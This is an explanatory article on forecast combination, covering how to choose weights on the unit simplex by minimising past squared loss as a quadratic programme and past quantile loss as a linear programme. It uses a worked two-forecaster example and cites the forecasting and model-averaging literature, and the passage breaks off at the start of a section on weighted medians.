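# Choosing forecast combination weights on the simplex: linear programmes under quantile loss, quadratic programmes under squared loss

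## Choosing forecast weights by how well they would have done

Forecast combination is the practice of merging several forecasts of the same quantity into a single one, usually by taking a weighted average. Suppose K forecasters each predict next year's inflation. An analyst multiplies every prediction by a number, that forecaster's combination weight, and adds up the products. With f_it for the prediction of forecaster i for period t, and w_i for the weight on that forecaster, the combined forecast for period t is

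w_1 f_1t + w_2 f_2t + … + w_K f_Kt

In the basic version the weights stay the same from period to period, and the whole difficulty lies in choosing them.

Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea of combining forecasts back at least to Francis Galton, who in 1906 looked at 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition and found that their average was very close to the truth. Retailers, energy forecasters, economists and epidemiologists now routinely combine forecasts. One much-studied case is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which the European Central Bank (ECB) asks experts every quarter to predict euro-area growth, inflation and unemployment.

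In the following invented example, two forecasters, A and B, predict the same quantity over four periods. A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low.

| Period | Outcome | Forecast of A | Forecast of B | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 10 | −3 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 14 | 2 | −3 |
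| 4 | 9 | 8 | 13 | 1 | −4 |

A and B have equally poor records by squared error, with a total of 30 each. But whenever one was too low, the other was too high.

### Why the past decides the weights

Bates and Granger (1969) argued in *The Combination of Forecasts* that anyone who simply wants a good forecast would be unwise to drop the worse of two forecasters. That forecaster may have used information that the other ignored, or assumed a different relationship between the variables. In the second case, they conceded, the combination need not beat the better of the two. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using weights derived from the past errors of each, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

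Past errors come in because the ideal weights depend on quantities that nobody observes directly. Take two unbiased forecasts, meaning forecasts whose errors average out to zero in the long run. Let their errors have standard deviations σ_1 and σ_2 and correlation ρ. With weight w on the first forecast and 1 − w on the second, the variance of the combined error is

w²σ_1² + (1 − w)²σ_2² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_1σ_2

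If the two standard deviations are equal and the errors uncorrelated, an equal mixture halves the error variance. If ρ is close to one, mixing helps little because the errors rarely cancel. The analyst must estimate σ_1, σ_2 and ρ from earlier forecasts and outcomes.

Bates and Granger also suggested a shortcut that ignores the correlation between forecasters' errors and makes each weight inversely proportional to the forecaster's total past squared error. A and B each get a weight of one half, since both totals are 30. Minimising the past loss of the combination itself accounts for how the errors combine, so a mediocre forecaster whose errors offset everyone else's can receive a large weight.

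In a 1984 paper in the *Journal of Forecasting*, Granger and Ramanathan regressed past outcomes on past forecasts by least squares and used the coefficients as weights. They compared three versions. One left the weights free, one made them sum to one (which reproduces the weights of Bates and Granger), and one left them free and added a constant. They recommended the version with the constant, based on forecasts of quarterly hog prices both inside and outside the sample. Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, replied that restrictions can still make sense when the aim is prediction, and reported small gains from them on forecasts of US national product.

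The dispute is partly about whether to judge weights on the data used to fit them or on new data. On the fitting data, a regression with fewer constraints can never do worse, because it can also choose any weights the more constrained one can. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) work through this ordering in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, and find that looser constraints tend to lower the bias of the combined forecast and raise its variance. The variance is the bigger worry when there are many forecasters and a short record. Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, had 23 forecasters from the ECB survey and estimation windows of 20 quarters, and ordinary least squares cannot uniquely determine 23 coefficients from 20 observations.

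### The unit simplex

Most methods therefore require the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one. The set of all such weight vectors is the unit simplex. *Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight* (2025) uses the same definition and lists forecast combination among its examples, along with the synthetic control method, which compares a treated group with a weighted average of untreated ones.

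For two forecasters, the weights are a point (w_1, w_2) in the plane. Weights that sum to one lie on the straight line through (0, 1) and (1, 0), and ruling out negative weights leaves only the segment between those two points. Each endpoint puts all the weight on one forecaster, and the midpoint is the simple average. A single number w, the weight on the first forecaster, determines the position on the segment.

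With three forecasters, the simplex is a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). On an edge at least one forecaster has zero weight, and inside the triangle all three have positive weight. With four forecasters the simplex is a solid tetrahedron, and with K forecasters it has K corners. The best weights are often on the boundary, where at least one forecaster has a weight of exactly zero.

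The simplest reason for the restrictions is that they let us read the weights as shares. A committee can interpret "seventy per cent A, thirty per cent B" more easily than weights of 1.9 and −0.6.

The combined forecast also stays within the range of the individual ones. In period 1, A forecast 6 and B forecast 11, so any weights on the simplex give a combined forecast between 6 and 11. Weights of −0.2 and 1.2 would give 12. If the weights summed to 0.9, two forecasts of 10 would combine to 9.

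Keeping the combined forecast within the range of the individual forecasts sometimes makes it less accurate. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, find negative weights useful when forecasts are very similar and miss on the same side. If both forecasts are too low, and the less reliable one is lower still, the best guess lies above both. In their two-forecaster case, the optimal weight on the less reliable forecast turns negative once the error correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. In this region, small mistakes in the estimated variances or correlation can change the weights a lot. Setting negative weights to zero makes the weights more stable and often improves the forecast, although Radchenko and colleagues consider zero an arbitrary cutoff.

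Finally, combining unbiased forecasts with weights that sum to one gives an unbiased forecast. With such weights, the combined error is the weighted sum of the individual errors (the algebra follows below), so it averages zero if each of them does. If all the forecasters run too low by the same amount, every combination on the simplex does too, and Granger and Ramanathan's constant is the natural correction.

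### The general problem

Let y_t be the outcome in period t, let T be the number of past periods, and let L be a loss function, a rule that attaches a cost to each size of error. The task is then to

minimise Σ_t L(y_t − Σ_i w_i f_it) over all weights w_1, …, w_K in the unit simplex,

where t runs over the T past periods and i over the K forecasters. The sum is the training loss: the total cost the combined forecast would have run up, had the analyst used these weights all along. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, solve exactly this problem for the ECB survey, with the squared error as L. Variants are easy to make. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) multiplies each period's squared error by a discount factor, to let recent periods count for more, and adds a constant.

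The sum-to-one rule simplifies the expression inside L. Because the weights add up to one, y_t equals Σ_i w_i y_t, and so

y_t − Σ_i w_i f_it = Σ_i w_i (y_t − f_it) = Σ_i w_i e_it

where e_it is the error of forecaster i in period t. The combined error is the weighted sum of the individual errors, with the same weights. Were the weights to sum to something else, a leftover term would remain, equal to the outcome itself times the shortfall from one. Zou and colleagues point out what follows: if the outcome is persistent, as most economic series are, the combined errors become persistent too, even when no single forecaster's errors are. With the rule in place the level of the outcome drops out, and the analyst needs only the table of errors.

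For the small data set, let w be the weight on A. The combined error is 4w − (1 − w) = 5w − 1 in period 1, 2 − 5w in period 2, 5w − 3 in period 3, and 5w − 4 in period 4.

Each expression is zero at one value of w, the break-even weight for that period. These weights are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, in period order. They all lie between 0 and 1 because in every period one of A and B was too high and the other too low. No single w makes all four expressions zero, so the best choice depends on the loss function.

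### Squared loss and quantile loss

Squared loss is r² for an error r. Doubling the error quadruples the loss, and positive and negative errors of the same size have the same loss.

Unlike squared loss, quantile loss (also called pinball loss) can differ for positive and negative errors of the same size. For a quantile level τ between 0 and 1, the loss is τr for a positive error r and (1 − τ)|r| for a negative one. At τ = 0.5, it is half the absolute error. At τ = 0.9, A's error of 4 in period 1 gives a loss of 3.6, while B's error of −4 in period 4 gives a loss of only 0.4. The squared loss is 16 for both.

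Squared loss and quantile loss lead to different forecasts even for someone who knows the outcome's whole probability distribution. Under squared loss the best forecast is the mean. Raising the forecast by a small step changes the expected loss by about minus twice the step times the average error (outcome minus forecast), so the expected loss is lowest when the average error is zero.

Under quantile loss, raising the forecast by a small step reduces the loss by τ per unit of the step if the outcome is above the forecast, and increases it by 1 − τ per unit if the outcome is below. The expected decrease and increase are equal when the probability of an outcome below the forecast is τ, so the best forecast is the τ-quantile, which is the median when τ = 0.5.

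Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that a mismatch between a forecast and the loss used to score it can mislead badly. He simulated a volatile asset value for 100,000 days. A "statistician" who knew how the data arose forecast the true mean every day, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day regardless of the data. The statistician had the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happened because absolute error favours the median, and the outcomes were so skewed that their median was less than half their mean. A forecaster who issued the median had a mean absolute error of 0.86.

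Squared loss is one of the Bregman losses, the full family for which the mean is the best forecast, and quantile loss is one of the generalised piecewise linear losses, the full family for which a quantile is the best forecast. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) sets out both families.

An analyst who combines forecasts has to know what the forecasters were trying to predict. If all of them report means, reweighting will rarely yield a good 90 per cent quantile, because the combination must stay within the range of their forecasts and the quantile will usually lie above it.

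### Convex functions and two kinds of programme

A function is convex if the line segment joining any two points of its graph never goes below the graph, as *Convex Functions* describes geometrically. If the feasible set is also convex, as the simplex is, any local minimum of the function over that set is a global minimum.

A linear programme (LP) is the problem of minimising a linear function subject to linear equalities and inequalities. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives the classic example of finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient.

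A convex quadratic programme (QP) also has linear constraints, but it minimises a quadratic function that does not curve downward in any direction. Least squares with non-negative coefficients is an example.

Squared loss turns the weight problem into a QP, and quantile loss turns it into an LP.

### Equal weights as the benchmark

The simplest choice is to give each of the K forecasters the weight 1/K. Equal weights are the centre of the simplex and require no past data. The ECB summarises each round of its survey this way, and Clemen's *Combining forecasts* (1989) records that the *Financial Times* regularly printed simple averages of economic forecasts. In theory, equal weights are seldom optimal under squared loss. Diebold and Shin note that when two unbiased forecasters have uncorrelated errors, the plain average is best only if the two error variances are equal. In practice, the plain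 average is hard to beat, so it serves as the standard of comparison.

With w = 0.5, the combined forecasts for the small data set are 8.5, 12.5, 11.5 and 10.5, and the errors are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The totals over the four periods are as follows.

| Training loss | A alone | B alone | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Quantile loss, τ = 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Quantile loss, τ = 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

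Equal weights lie in the simplex, so the weights that minimise training loss over it always do at least as well as equal weights on the periods used for fitting. A fair comparison uses later periods, whose outcomes the analyst had not seen when choosing the weights.

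## Squared loss and the quadratic programme

Under squared loss, the training loss is a quadratic function of the weights, because each combined error is a weighted sum of the individual forecasts' errors. A small matrix holds all the coefficients of this function.

### From the error table to the product matrix

Let E be the error matrix, with one row per period and one column per forecaster. For the small data set its columns are (4, −3, 2, 1) for A and (−1, 2, −3, −4) for B. Multiplying row t of E by the column of weights w gives w_1e_1t + … + w_Ke_Kt, the combined error in period t. The product Ew therefore lists all T combined errors, and the training loss is the sum of the squares of its entries. With a prime for the transpose (rows and columns swapped),

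training loss = (Ew)'(Ew) = w'E'Ew = w'Gw, where G = E'E.

The product matrix G has K rows and K columns. Its entry for forecasters i and j is G_ij = Σ_t e_it e_jt. On the diagonal stands each forecaster's total squared error. An entry off the diagonal is positive when two forecasters tend to miss on the same side and negative when they tend to miss on opposite sides. For A and B, the diagonal entries are 30 and the other two are −4 − 6 − 6 − 4 = −20. With weight w on A, the training loss is

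30w² − 40w(1 − w) + 30(1 − w)² = 100w² − 100w + 30.

This parabola is lowest at w = 0.5, so equal weights are the best choice here. Their loss is 5, compared with 30 for either forecaster alone.

For any number of forecasters the problem is to

minimise w'Gw subject to w_1 + … + w_K = 1 and w_i ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, K.

There is one equality and there are K inequalities. No upper limits are necessary, because non-negative weights that sum to one cannot exceed one.

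Dividing G by T changes the loss from a total to an average without changing the best weights. If every forecaster's errors average zero, G/T is the sample covariance matrix of the errors. Thompson, Qian and Vasnev (2022), in *Flexible global forecast combinations*, write the problem as minimising w'Σw, where Σ is that covariance matrix, and obtain the various weighting schemes by changing only the set of permitted weights. If a forecaster is biased, G/T also includes the squared bias, so the loss penalises a steady tendency to forecast too low just as it penalises volatility. Conflitti and colleagues point out that investors face nearly the same problem when they look for the lowest-variance share portfolio without short selling.

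### Why the loss never curves downward

Start from any weights w and move a distance s in any direction v. The loss becomes

(w + sv)'G(w + sv) = w'Gw + 2s v'Gw + s² v'Gv.

The last term determines the curvature, and v'Gv = (Ev)'(Ev) is a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. G is therefore positive semidefinite, so the loss curves upward or runs straight in every direction and the problem is a convex QP. This holds however the errors arose, even with more forecasters than periods. In that case some directions v have Ev = 0, which can leave several weight vectors tied for best (see the section on uniqueness).

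The T periods enter the problem only through G, which has K(K + 1)/2 distinct entries. For the 23 forecasters Diebold and Shin studied, that is 276 numbers, however many quarters the record covers. When a new outcome arrives, the analyst adds e_it e_jt to each entry and can then discard that period's errors. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, use the same property to average the predictions of several classifiers, models that assign probabilities to categories. Their loss is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome coded as ones and zeros. They compute one matrix per category in advance, so the size of the QP does not depend on the number of examples.

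An analyst who wants a single set of weights for related tasks, such as forecasting growth, inflation and unemployment, can add the tasks' matrices, which makes the total loss w'(G_1 + G_2 + G_3)w. Thompson and colleagues note this for the covariance version, but warn that it treats the tasks as if they were all alike.

Adding the same constant β to every entry of G raises the loss by exactly β for all weights on the simplex, because the weights sum to one. *Standard Quadratic Formulations of Many NP Problems* (Miri, Emami and Wang, 2026) lists this among the changes that leave the best weights unchanged. In forecasting, such a constant comes from a shock that no forecaster anticipated and that is uncorrelated with their individual errors. The shock makes every forecaster look less accurate and their errors look more alike, but it does not change the best weights.

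### The conditions that identify the best weights

Suppose forecaster i is active, meaning that w_i is above zero, and the analyst moves a small weight s from i to another forecaster j. The loss changes by

2s[(Gw)_j − (Gw)_i]

plus a term in s² that is negligible for small s. If w is already the best choice, no such move can lower the loss, so (Gw)_j must be at least as large as (Gw)_i. If j is active too, the reverse move is also possible, and the two values must be equal. At the best weights, therefore, for some number c:

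- (Gw)_i = c for every active forecaster;
- (Gw)_i ≥ c for every forecaster with zero weight.

These are the optimality conditions of the QP. Because the loss is convex, they are sufficient as well as necessary. For any other weights z on the simplex, convexity gives z'Gz ≥ w'Gw + 2(Gw)'(z − w). Under the conditions, (Gw)'z ≥ c and (Gw)'w = c, so z cannot have a lower loss than w. Since w'Gw = (Gw)'w, the minimum loss is c.

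The quantity (Gw)_i is the sum over time of forecaster i's error multiplied by the combined error, so it measures how closely i's errors align with the combination's. At the optimal weights, all active forecasters have the same value. An excluded forecaster's value is at least as large, so giving it weight would not reduce the squared loss.

At equal weights, the combined errors of A and B are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The sum of the products of A's errors with the combined errors is 6 + 1.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 5, and the same sum for B is −1.5 − 1 + 1.5 + 6 = 5. Both equal the minimum loss.

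Now add a third forecaster, C, with errors 2, −1, −1 and −2. C's total squared error is 10, a third of A's or B's. Yet the sum of products of C's errors with the combined errors is 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 7, which is above the current loss of 5, so C gets no weight. Moving a tenth of the weight to C and leaving 0.45 on each of the others would raise the loss to 5.41. Although C is by far the best individual forecaster, adding it doesn't reduce the loss, because C errs in the same direction as the average of A and B in every period, and by more.

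If the analyst knows which forecasters are active, the weights follow from a formula. Let S be the set of active forecasters, G_SS the part of G that concerns them, and 1 a column of ones. The equality conditions are G_SS w_S = c1, so w_S = cG_SS^(−1)1. The weights must sum to one, which fixes c = 1/(1'G_SS^(−1)1), and hence

w_S = G_SS^(−1)1 / (1'G_SS^(−1)1),

provided that G_SS has an inverse. For A and B, G^(−1)1 is (0.1, 0.1), so each weight is 0.5 and c is 1/0.2 = 5.

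If S contains every forecaster, this is the general formula for weights that must sum to one but may be negative. Wang and colleagues note that Bates and Granger treated only pairs of forecasts, and the formula extends their result to any number. Finding S is the hard part when weights are restricted to the simplex. There are 2^K − 1 possible sets, which is more than eight million for 23 forecasters. According to Zou and colleagues, simplex weights have no general closed form because nobody can tell in advance which inequalities will bind. Algorithms for the QP find S without trying every set.

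### Two forecasters: a weighted mean of break-even weights

With two forecasters the solution has a simpler reading. Let w be the weight on the first forecaster, and let d_t be the difference between the two forecasts in period t. The combined error changes by d_t, up or down, as w goes from 0 to 1, and it is zero at the break-even weight b_t. Its size is therefore |d_t| times the distance between w and b_t, and the training loss is

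Σ_t d_t²(w − b_t)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σ_t d_t² b_t / Σ_t d_t²,

the mean of the break-even weights, with the squared differences between the forecasts as weights. If it falls below 0 or above 1, the best permitted weight is the nearer end, because the loss is a parabola that rises steadily on both sides of its lowest point. Only the final mean needs clipping. Single break-even weights may lie outside the range, as they do whenever both forecasters miss on the same side by different amounts.

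A and B are 5 apart in every period, so all four break-even weights count equally, and the mean of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.5.

Squaring gives periods of wide disagreement between the forecasts a large influence on the best weight. Suppose that in a fifth period A is exactly right, so that the break-even weight is 1. If B is off by 1, the period has weight 1 against 100 for the other four together, and the best weight on A rises only from 0.5 to 0.505. If B is off by 10, the fifth period has weight 100, and the best weight rises to 0.75. Periods in which the two forecasts coincide have no influence, however bad both were, because the choice of w does not affect the error.

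### When a forecaster gets zero weight

Suppose two unbiased forecasters have error variances 1 and 4 and covariance 1.2, and their covariance matrix replaces G. If all the weight is on the first forecaster, (Gw)_1 is its variance, 1, and (Gw)_2 is the covariance, 1.2. The excluded forecaster has the larger value, so the conditions hold and (1, 0) is the best point on the simplex.

The more volatile of two forecasters gets zero weight when the covariance is at least as large as the smaller variance. Dividing both by the product of the standard deviations gives the rule of Radchenko and colleagues, that the correlation must be at least the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. Here the correlation is 1.2/(1 × 2) = 0.6 and the ratio is 0.5. If negative weights were allowed, the weights would be about 1.08 and −0.08, and the error variance would fall from 1 to about 0.985, a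 reduction of 1.5 per cent that the analyst could achieve only by knowing the true variances and covariance. If the errors were uncorrelated, the more volatile forecaster would get a weight of 0.2 and the variance would fall to 0.8.

With more forecasters, modest correlations can be enough to give one of them zero weight. Suppose five forecasters each have error variance 1. The first four have uncorrelated errors, and the fifth has a correlation of 0.3 with each of them. If the first four get weights of 0.25 each, each of their errors has covariance 0.25 with the combined error. The fifth's error has a higher covariance of 0.3, so the fifth forecaster gets zero weight. Radchenko and colleagues derive the general condition, in which a forecaster's overlaps with the others add up, so a forecaster in a large panel can easily become redundant without closely resembling any other.

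Some analysts solve the problem with negative weights allowed, then set any negative weights to zero and rescale the rest. For two forecasters this gives the QP's answer, but for three or more it may not. Suppose the variances are 1, 1 and 4, and the only non-zero covariance is 1.5, between the first and third forecasters. The unrestricted weights are 0.667, 0.467 and −0.133. Deleting the last and rescaling gives 0.588 and 0.412, with an error variance of 0.516. The QP gives 0.5 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.5. The first forecaster's weight exceeded the second's only because the negative weight on the third offset some of the first's error, so the first two should have equal weights once the third is dropped.

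Zou and colleagues use a result from portfolio theory by Jagannathan and Ma to describe the constraint as a correction to the covariance matrix. Suppose an excluded forecaster's value in the optimality conditions exceeds c by ρ. The simplex weights then equal the weights found without a sign restriction from an altered matrix, in which that forecaster's variance is reduced by 2ρ and its covariances with the active forecasters by ρ. In the example with variances 1 and 4, ρ is 0.2, so the altered variance is 3.6 and the altered covariance is 1, which makes the unrestricted weight on the second forecaster exactly zero. High sample covariances are often partly due to chance, so reducing them can be sensible.

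### Missing forecasts and the loss of convexity

The convexity proof assumes that G = E'E for a complete table of errors E, but real panels have gaps. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes the Survey of Professional Forecasters as "highly unbalanced", with forecasters who skip rounds, join late or leave. A natural shortcut is to build G pair by pair, averaging each product of errors over the periods in which both forecasters took part. The entries then come from different periods, so G is not computed from a single error table and the proof no longer applies.

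Three periods are enough to cause trouble. In period 1 both forecasters have an error of 2. In period 2 only the first takes part, and in period 3 only the second, each with no error. Either forecaster's average squared error is (4 + 0)/2 = 2, but the average product over their one shared period is 4. Halving every entry, which does not affect the best weights, gives a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 2 off it. The implied correlation is 2, which is impossible. The loss is

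w² + 4w(1 − w) + (1 − w)² = 1 + 2w(1 − w),

which is 1 at both ends of the simplex and 1.5 in the middle. There are two minima, and equal weights are the worst choice. The optimality conditions no longer separate good points from bad ones: they hold at both ends and also at the midpoint, where both values are 1.5.

One remedy is to fill the gaps before computing G. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* fills them with forecasters' earlier submissions. Filling the gaps guarantees convexity, but the weights then depend partly on the filled-in values. Keeping only forecasters with complete records also works, but it discards data and may leave an unrepresentative group.

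Thompson and colleagues instead add a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights, which is equivalent to adding λ to each diagonal entry of a covariance estimate that allows for missing data. In the example, any λ above 1 makes the loss convex again and moves the minimum to equal weights. In general, the weights approach 1/K as λ grows, so a λ chosen only to make the loss convex may move the weights closer to 1/K than the analyst intended.

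If the quadratic form need not be convex, minimising it over the simplex is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Optimisers call this general problem a standard quadratic programme, and *On Tractable Convex Relaxations of Standard Quadratic Optimization Problems under Sparsity Constraints* (2023) describes the class as "the simplest of the hard problems".

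The proof uses a theorem about graphs that Motzkin and Straus published in 1965. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by lines. A clique is a group of points that are all joined to one another, and the clique number ω is the size of the largest clique. Finding ω is NP-hard. In the form that *Stiefel optimization is NP-hard* (2025) uses, the theorem is that the sum of x_i x_j over all joined pairs, with each pair counted twice, has a maximum of 1 − 1/ω over the simplex.

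Miri and colleagues give a version for minimisation. Their matrix has 1 on the diagonal, 0 for each joined pair and 2 for each pair that is not joined. If two unjoined points both have positive weight, the loss is a concave function of how that weight is split between them, so moving all of their weight to one of the two lowers the loss. Repeating this step leaves weight only on a clique. There the loss is the sum of the squared weights, which equal weights minimise, at one divided by the size of the clique. The overall minimum is therefore 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique, and a method that could always find this minimum could also find the largest clique. The matrix from the incomplete panel is the smallest interesting case, with two points that are not joined.

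Now there are three points, with points 1 and 2 joined and point 3 on its own. Equal weights on points 1 and 2 give the minimum loss, 0.5. Putting all the weight on point 3 gives a loss of 1, and every small move away from there increases the loss, so a method that only looks for nearby improvements would stop there, at twice the minimum loss.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a panel with a few gaps may well produce a convex problem. *Global Solutions of Nonconvex Standard Quadratic Programs via Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2018) sets out exact methods for problems that are not convex. Limiting the number of active forecasters can make the problem NP-hard even when G curves upward in every direction, as *On Tractable Convex Relaxations* notes for the same constraint on portfolios.

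### Mallows and jackknife averaging

The errors in E should come from forecasts made before the outcome was known. When the forecasters are regression models fitted to the same T observations, their errors are residuals, which make large models look more accurate than they are.

Suppose one least-squares regression contains all the variables of another, and the smaller and larger models have residual sums of squares a and b, with a > b. The sum of the products of their residuals is then also b. With weight w on the smaller model and 1 − w on the larger, the training loss is b + w²(a − b), which is lowest at w = 0. Minimising this loss therefore gives all the weight to the larger model, even if its extra variables are pure noise.

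Hansen (2007), in *Least Squares Model Averaging*, corrects for this with a criterion that the statistician Colin Mallows had devised for choosing a single model. With k_i for the number of coefficients in model i, k for the column of these numbers and σ² for the variance of the regression error, the criterion is

w'Gw + 2σ²k'w.

On average, the criterion equals the expected squared error of the combined fit plus a constant. It differs from the earlier quadratic programme only by a linear term. In the optimality conditions, (Gw)_i + σ²k_i replaces (Gw)_i, so a model with more coefficients has to reduce the error by more to keep a positive weight. Because the weights sum to one, the criterion can also be written as a pure quadratic form with matrix entries G_ij + σ²(k_i + k_j), which has the same curvature within the simplex as G.

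For the two nested regressions the criterion is lowest at

w = σ²(k_2 − k_1)/(a − b),

or at 1 if this is larger, where k_1 and k_2 are the numbers of coefficients in the smaller and the larger model. With 56 observations, two and six coefficients, and residual sums of squares of 120 and 100, the usual estimate of σ² from the larger model is 100/50 = 2. The smaller model then gets 2 × 4/20 = 0.4. This is the reciprocal of the F-statistic for the four extra variables, 2.5, which is the standard measure of whether they improve the fit by more than chance would.

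In Hansen's simulations, the averaged model often had a lower expected squared error than the best single model chosen with hindsight. His theory assumes that the regression error has the same variance for all observations.

Hansen and Racine (2012), in *Jackknife model averaging*, drop that assumption and use leave-one-out errors instead of a penalty. They re-estimate each model without observation t and record its error in predicting that observation. A large model that has fitted noise predicts the omitted observation badly. With Ẽ for the matrix of these errors, the criterion is w'Ẽ'Ẽw/T, which is convex for the same reason as before. The calculation needs only one regression per model, because each leave-one-out error is the ordinary residual divided by one minus the observation's leverage, which measures the observation's pull on its own fitted value. In their simulations, the two methods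 performed almost identically when the error variance was constant, and the jackknife had a clearly lower mean squared error when it was not.

Hansen and Racine also defend excluding negative weights. For nested regressions, weights outside the simplex give an inadmissible estimator, meaning that some other estimator is never worse and sometimes better. This argument applies to models fitted to the same data but not to survey forecasters, for whom Radchenko and colleagues' argument for negative weights still holds.

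Their optimality theory covers random samples, and forecasting h periods ahead raises a further problem because errors fewer than h periods apart share some of the same shocks. Leaving out one observation therefore does not remove its influence. Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, shows in a simple model that the correct penalty on coefficients can approach h times the usual one. He recommends leaving out every observation fewer than h periods away from the one to be predicted. The resulting errors go into the same QP. In a simulation with 50 observations and forecasts four periods ahead, weights from this criterion gave the lowest mean squared forecast error of the five methods he compared, for every value of the parameter he varied.

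## Quantile loss and the linear programme

The quantile loss of a combined forecast with error r is the larger of τr and (τ − 1)r. These two straight lines cross at r = 0, where the loss has a kink. The loss has slope τ when the forecast is too low and τ − 1 when it is too high.

Quantile loss is the larger of two linear functions of the error, and each combined error is linear in the weights, so each period's loss is convex in the weights. The training loss sums T of these losses, so it is convex too, and its graph consists of flat pieces that meet along creases. Each crease is the set of weights that make one period's combined error zero. With two forecasters the creases are the break-even weights, and with three they are straight lines across the triangle. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, note that the kink at zero error makes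 this loss slightly harder to minimise than squared loss. Setting the derivative to zero rarely finds the minimum, because the minimum usually lies on a crease, where the derivative does not exist.

Under squared loss, the analyst needs only G, not the full error table, to choose the weights. Quantile loss has no such summary, because the slope that applies to a period depends on the sign of its combined error, which can change with the weights. If every error of A and B had the opposite sign, G would be the same, since each entry is a sum of products of two errors, and so would the least-squares weights. But the best weight on A at τ = 0.9 would move from 0.4 to 0.6, as the calculation below implies.

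Even at τ = 0.5, where the loss ignores the sign of the combined error, G does not determine the loss. Two periods with errors (3, −6) and (4, −8) add as much to G as one period with errors (5, −10), but at any weights their absolute combined errors sum to 7/5 of the single period's.

### The slopes for the running data

With weight w on A, the combined errors are 5w − 1, 2 − 5w, 5w − 3 and 5w − 4. When w is below 0.2, the error in period 2 is positive and the other three are negative, and all four move towards zero as w rises. Period 2 therefore contributes −5τ to the slope of the training loss, and each of the other periods contributes −5(1 − τ), for a total of 10τ − 15. When w passes a period's break-even weight, the error in that period changes sign. Its contribution to the slope then changes from −5(1 − τ) to 5τ or from −5τ to 5(1 − τ), which is an increase of 5 in either case.

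| Range of w | Slope, τ = 0.1 | Slope, τ = 0.5 | Slope, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | −14 | −10 | −6 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −9 | −5 | −1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

The minimum is where the slope turns from negative to positive. The losses at the ends of these ranges are as follows.

| Weight on A | Loss, τ = 0.1 | Loss, τ = 0.5 | Loss, τ = 0.9 |
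|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 5 | 6.6 |

At τ = 0.9 the best weight on A is 0.4, with a loss of 1.2, against 1.6 for equal weights. At τ = 0.1 the best weight on A is 0.6, with a loss of 2.0. B's forecasts were higher than A's in three of the four periods, so a higher quantile level moves weight towards B. At τ = 0.5 every weight on A from 0.4 to 0.6 gives the minimum loss of 2, so the best weights are not unique (see the section on uniqueness).

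The slope between 0.4 and 0.6 is 10τ − 5, which is negative for τ below 0.5 and positive for τ above it. As τ rises, the best weight therefore stays at 0.6 until the median and then jumps to 0.4. Koenker, in *Quantile Regression*, shows the same behaviour for a line fitted to five points. Ten lines pass through pairs of those points, but only four of them are ever the best fit, each for its own range of τ.

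The best weights need not give a good quantile forecast. At τ = 0.1, about one outcome in ten should fall below the forecast. With w = 0.6, the combined forecasts are 8, 13, 11 and 10, and two of the four outcomes, 12 and 9, fall below their forecasts. No weights on the simplex keep the forecast at or below all four outcomes, because period 2 requires w ≤ 0.4 and period 4 requires w ≥ 0.8.

Adding a constant to the combination would solve this problem. In a regression with a constant and p coefficients, if N of the n outcomes lie below the fitted values, τ must be between N/n and (N + p)/n, barring coincidences in the data (Koenker, 2017, *Quantile regression 40 years on*). The argument needs only the constant, so the rule also holds for simplex weights plus a constant if p is replaced by the number of outcomes fitted exactly.

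*Modelling uncertainty in financial tail risk* (Storti and Wang, 2021) includes a constant and leaves the weights unconstrained, following earlier work by Giacomini and Komunjer. It combines eight models' forecasts of the 2.5 per cent quantile of daily returns on six stock indices. Over 2,000 later days, the share of returns below the combined forecast was between 0.90 and 1.32 times the 2.5 per cent target, depending on the index.

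### A weighted median of break-even weights

At τ = 0.5, the training loss for two forecasters is

½ Σ_t |d_t| |w − b_t|,

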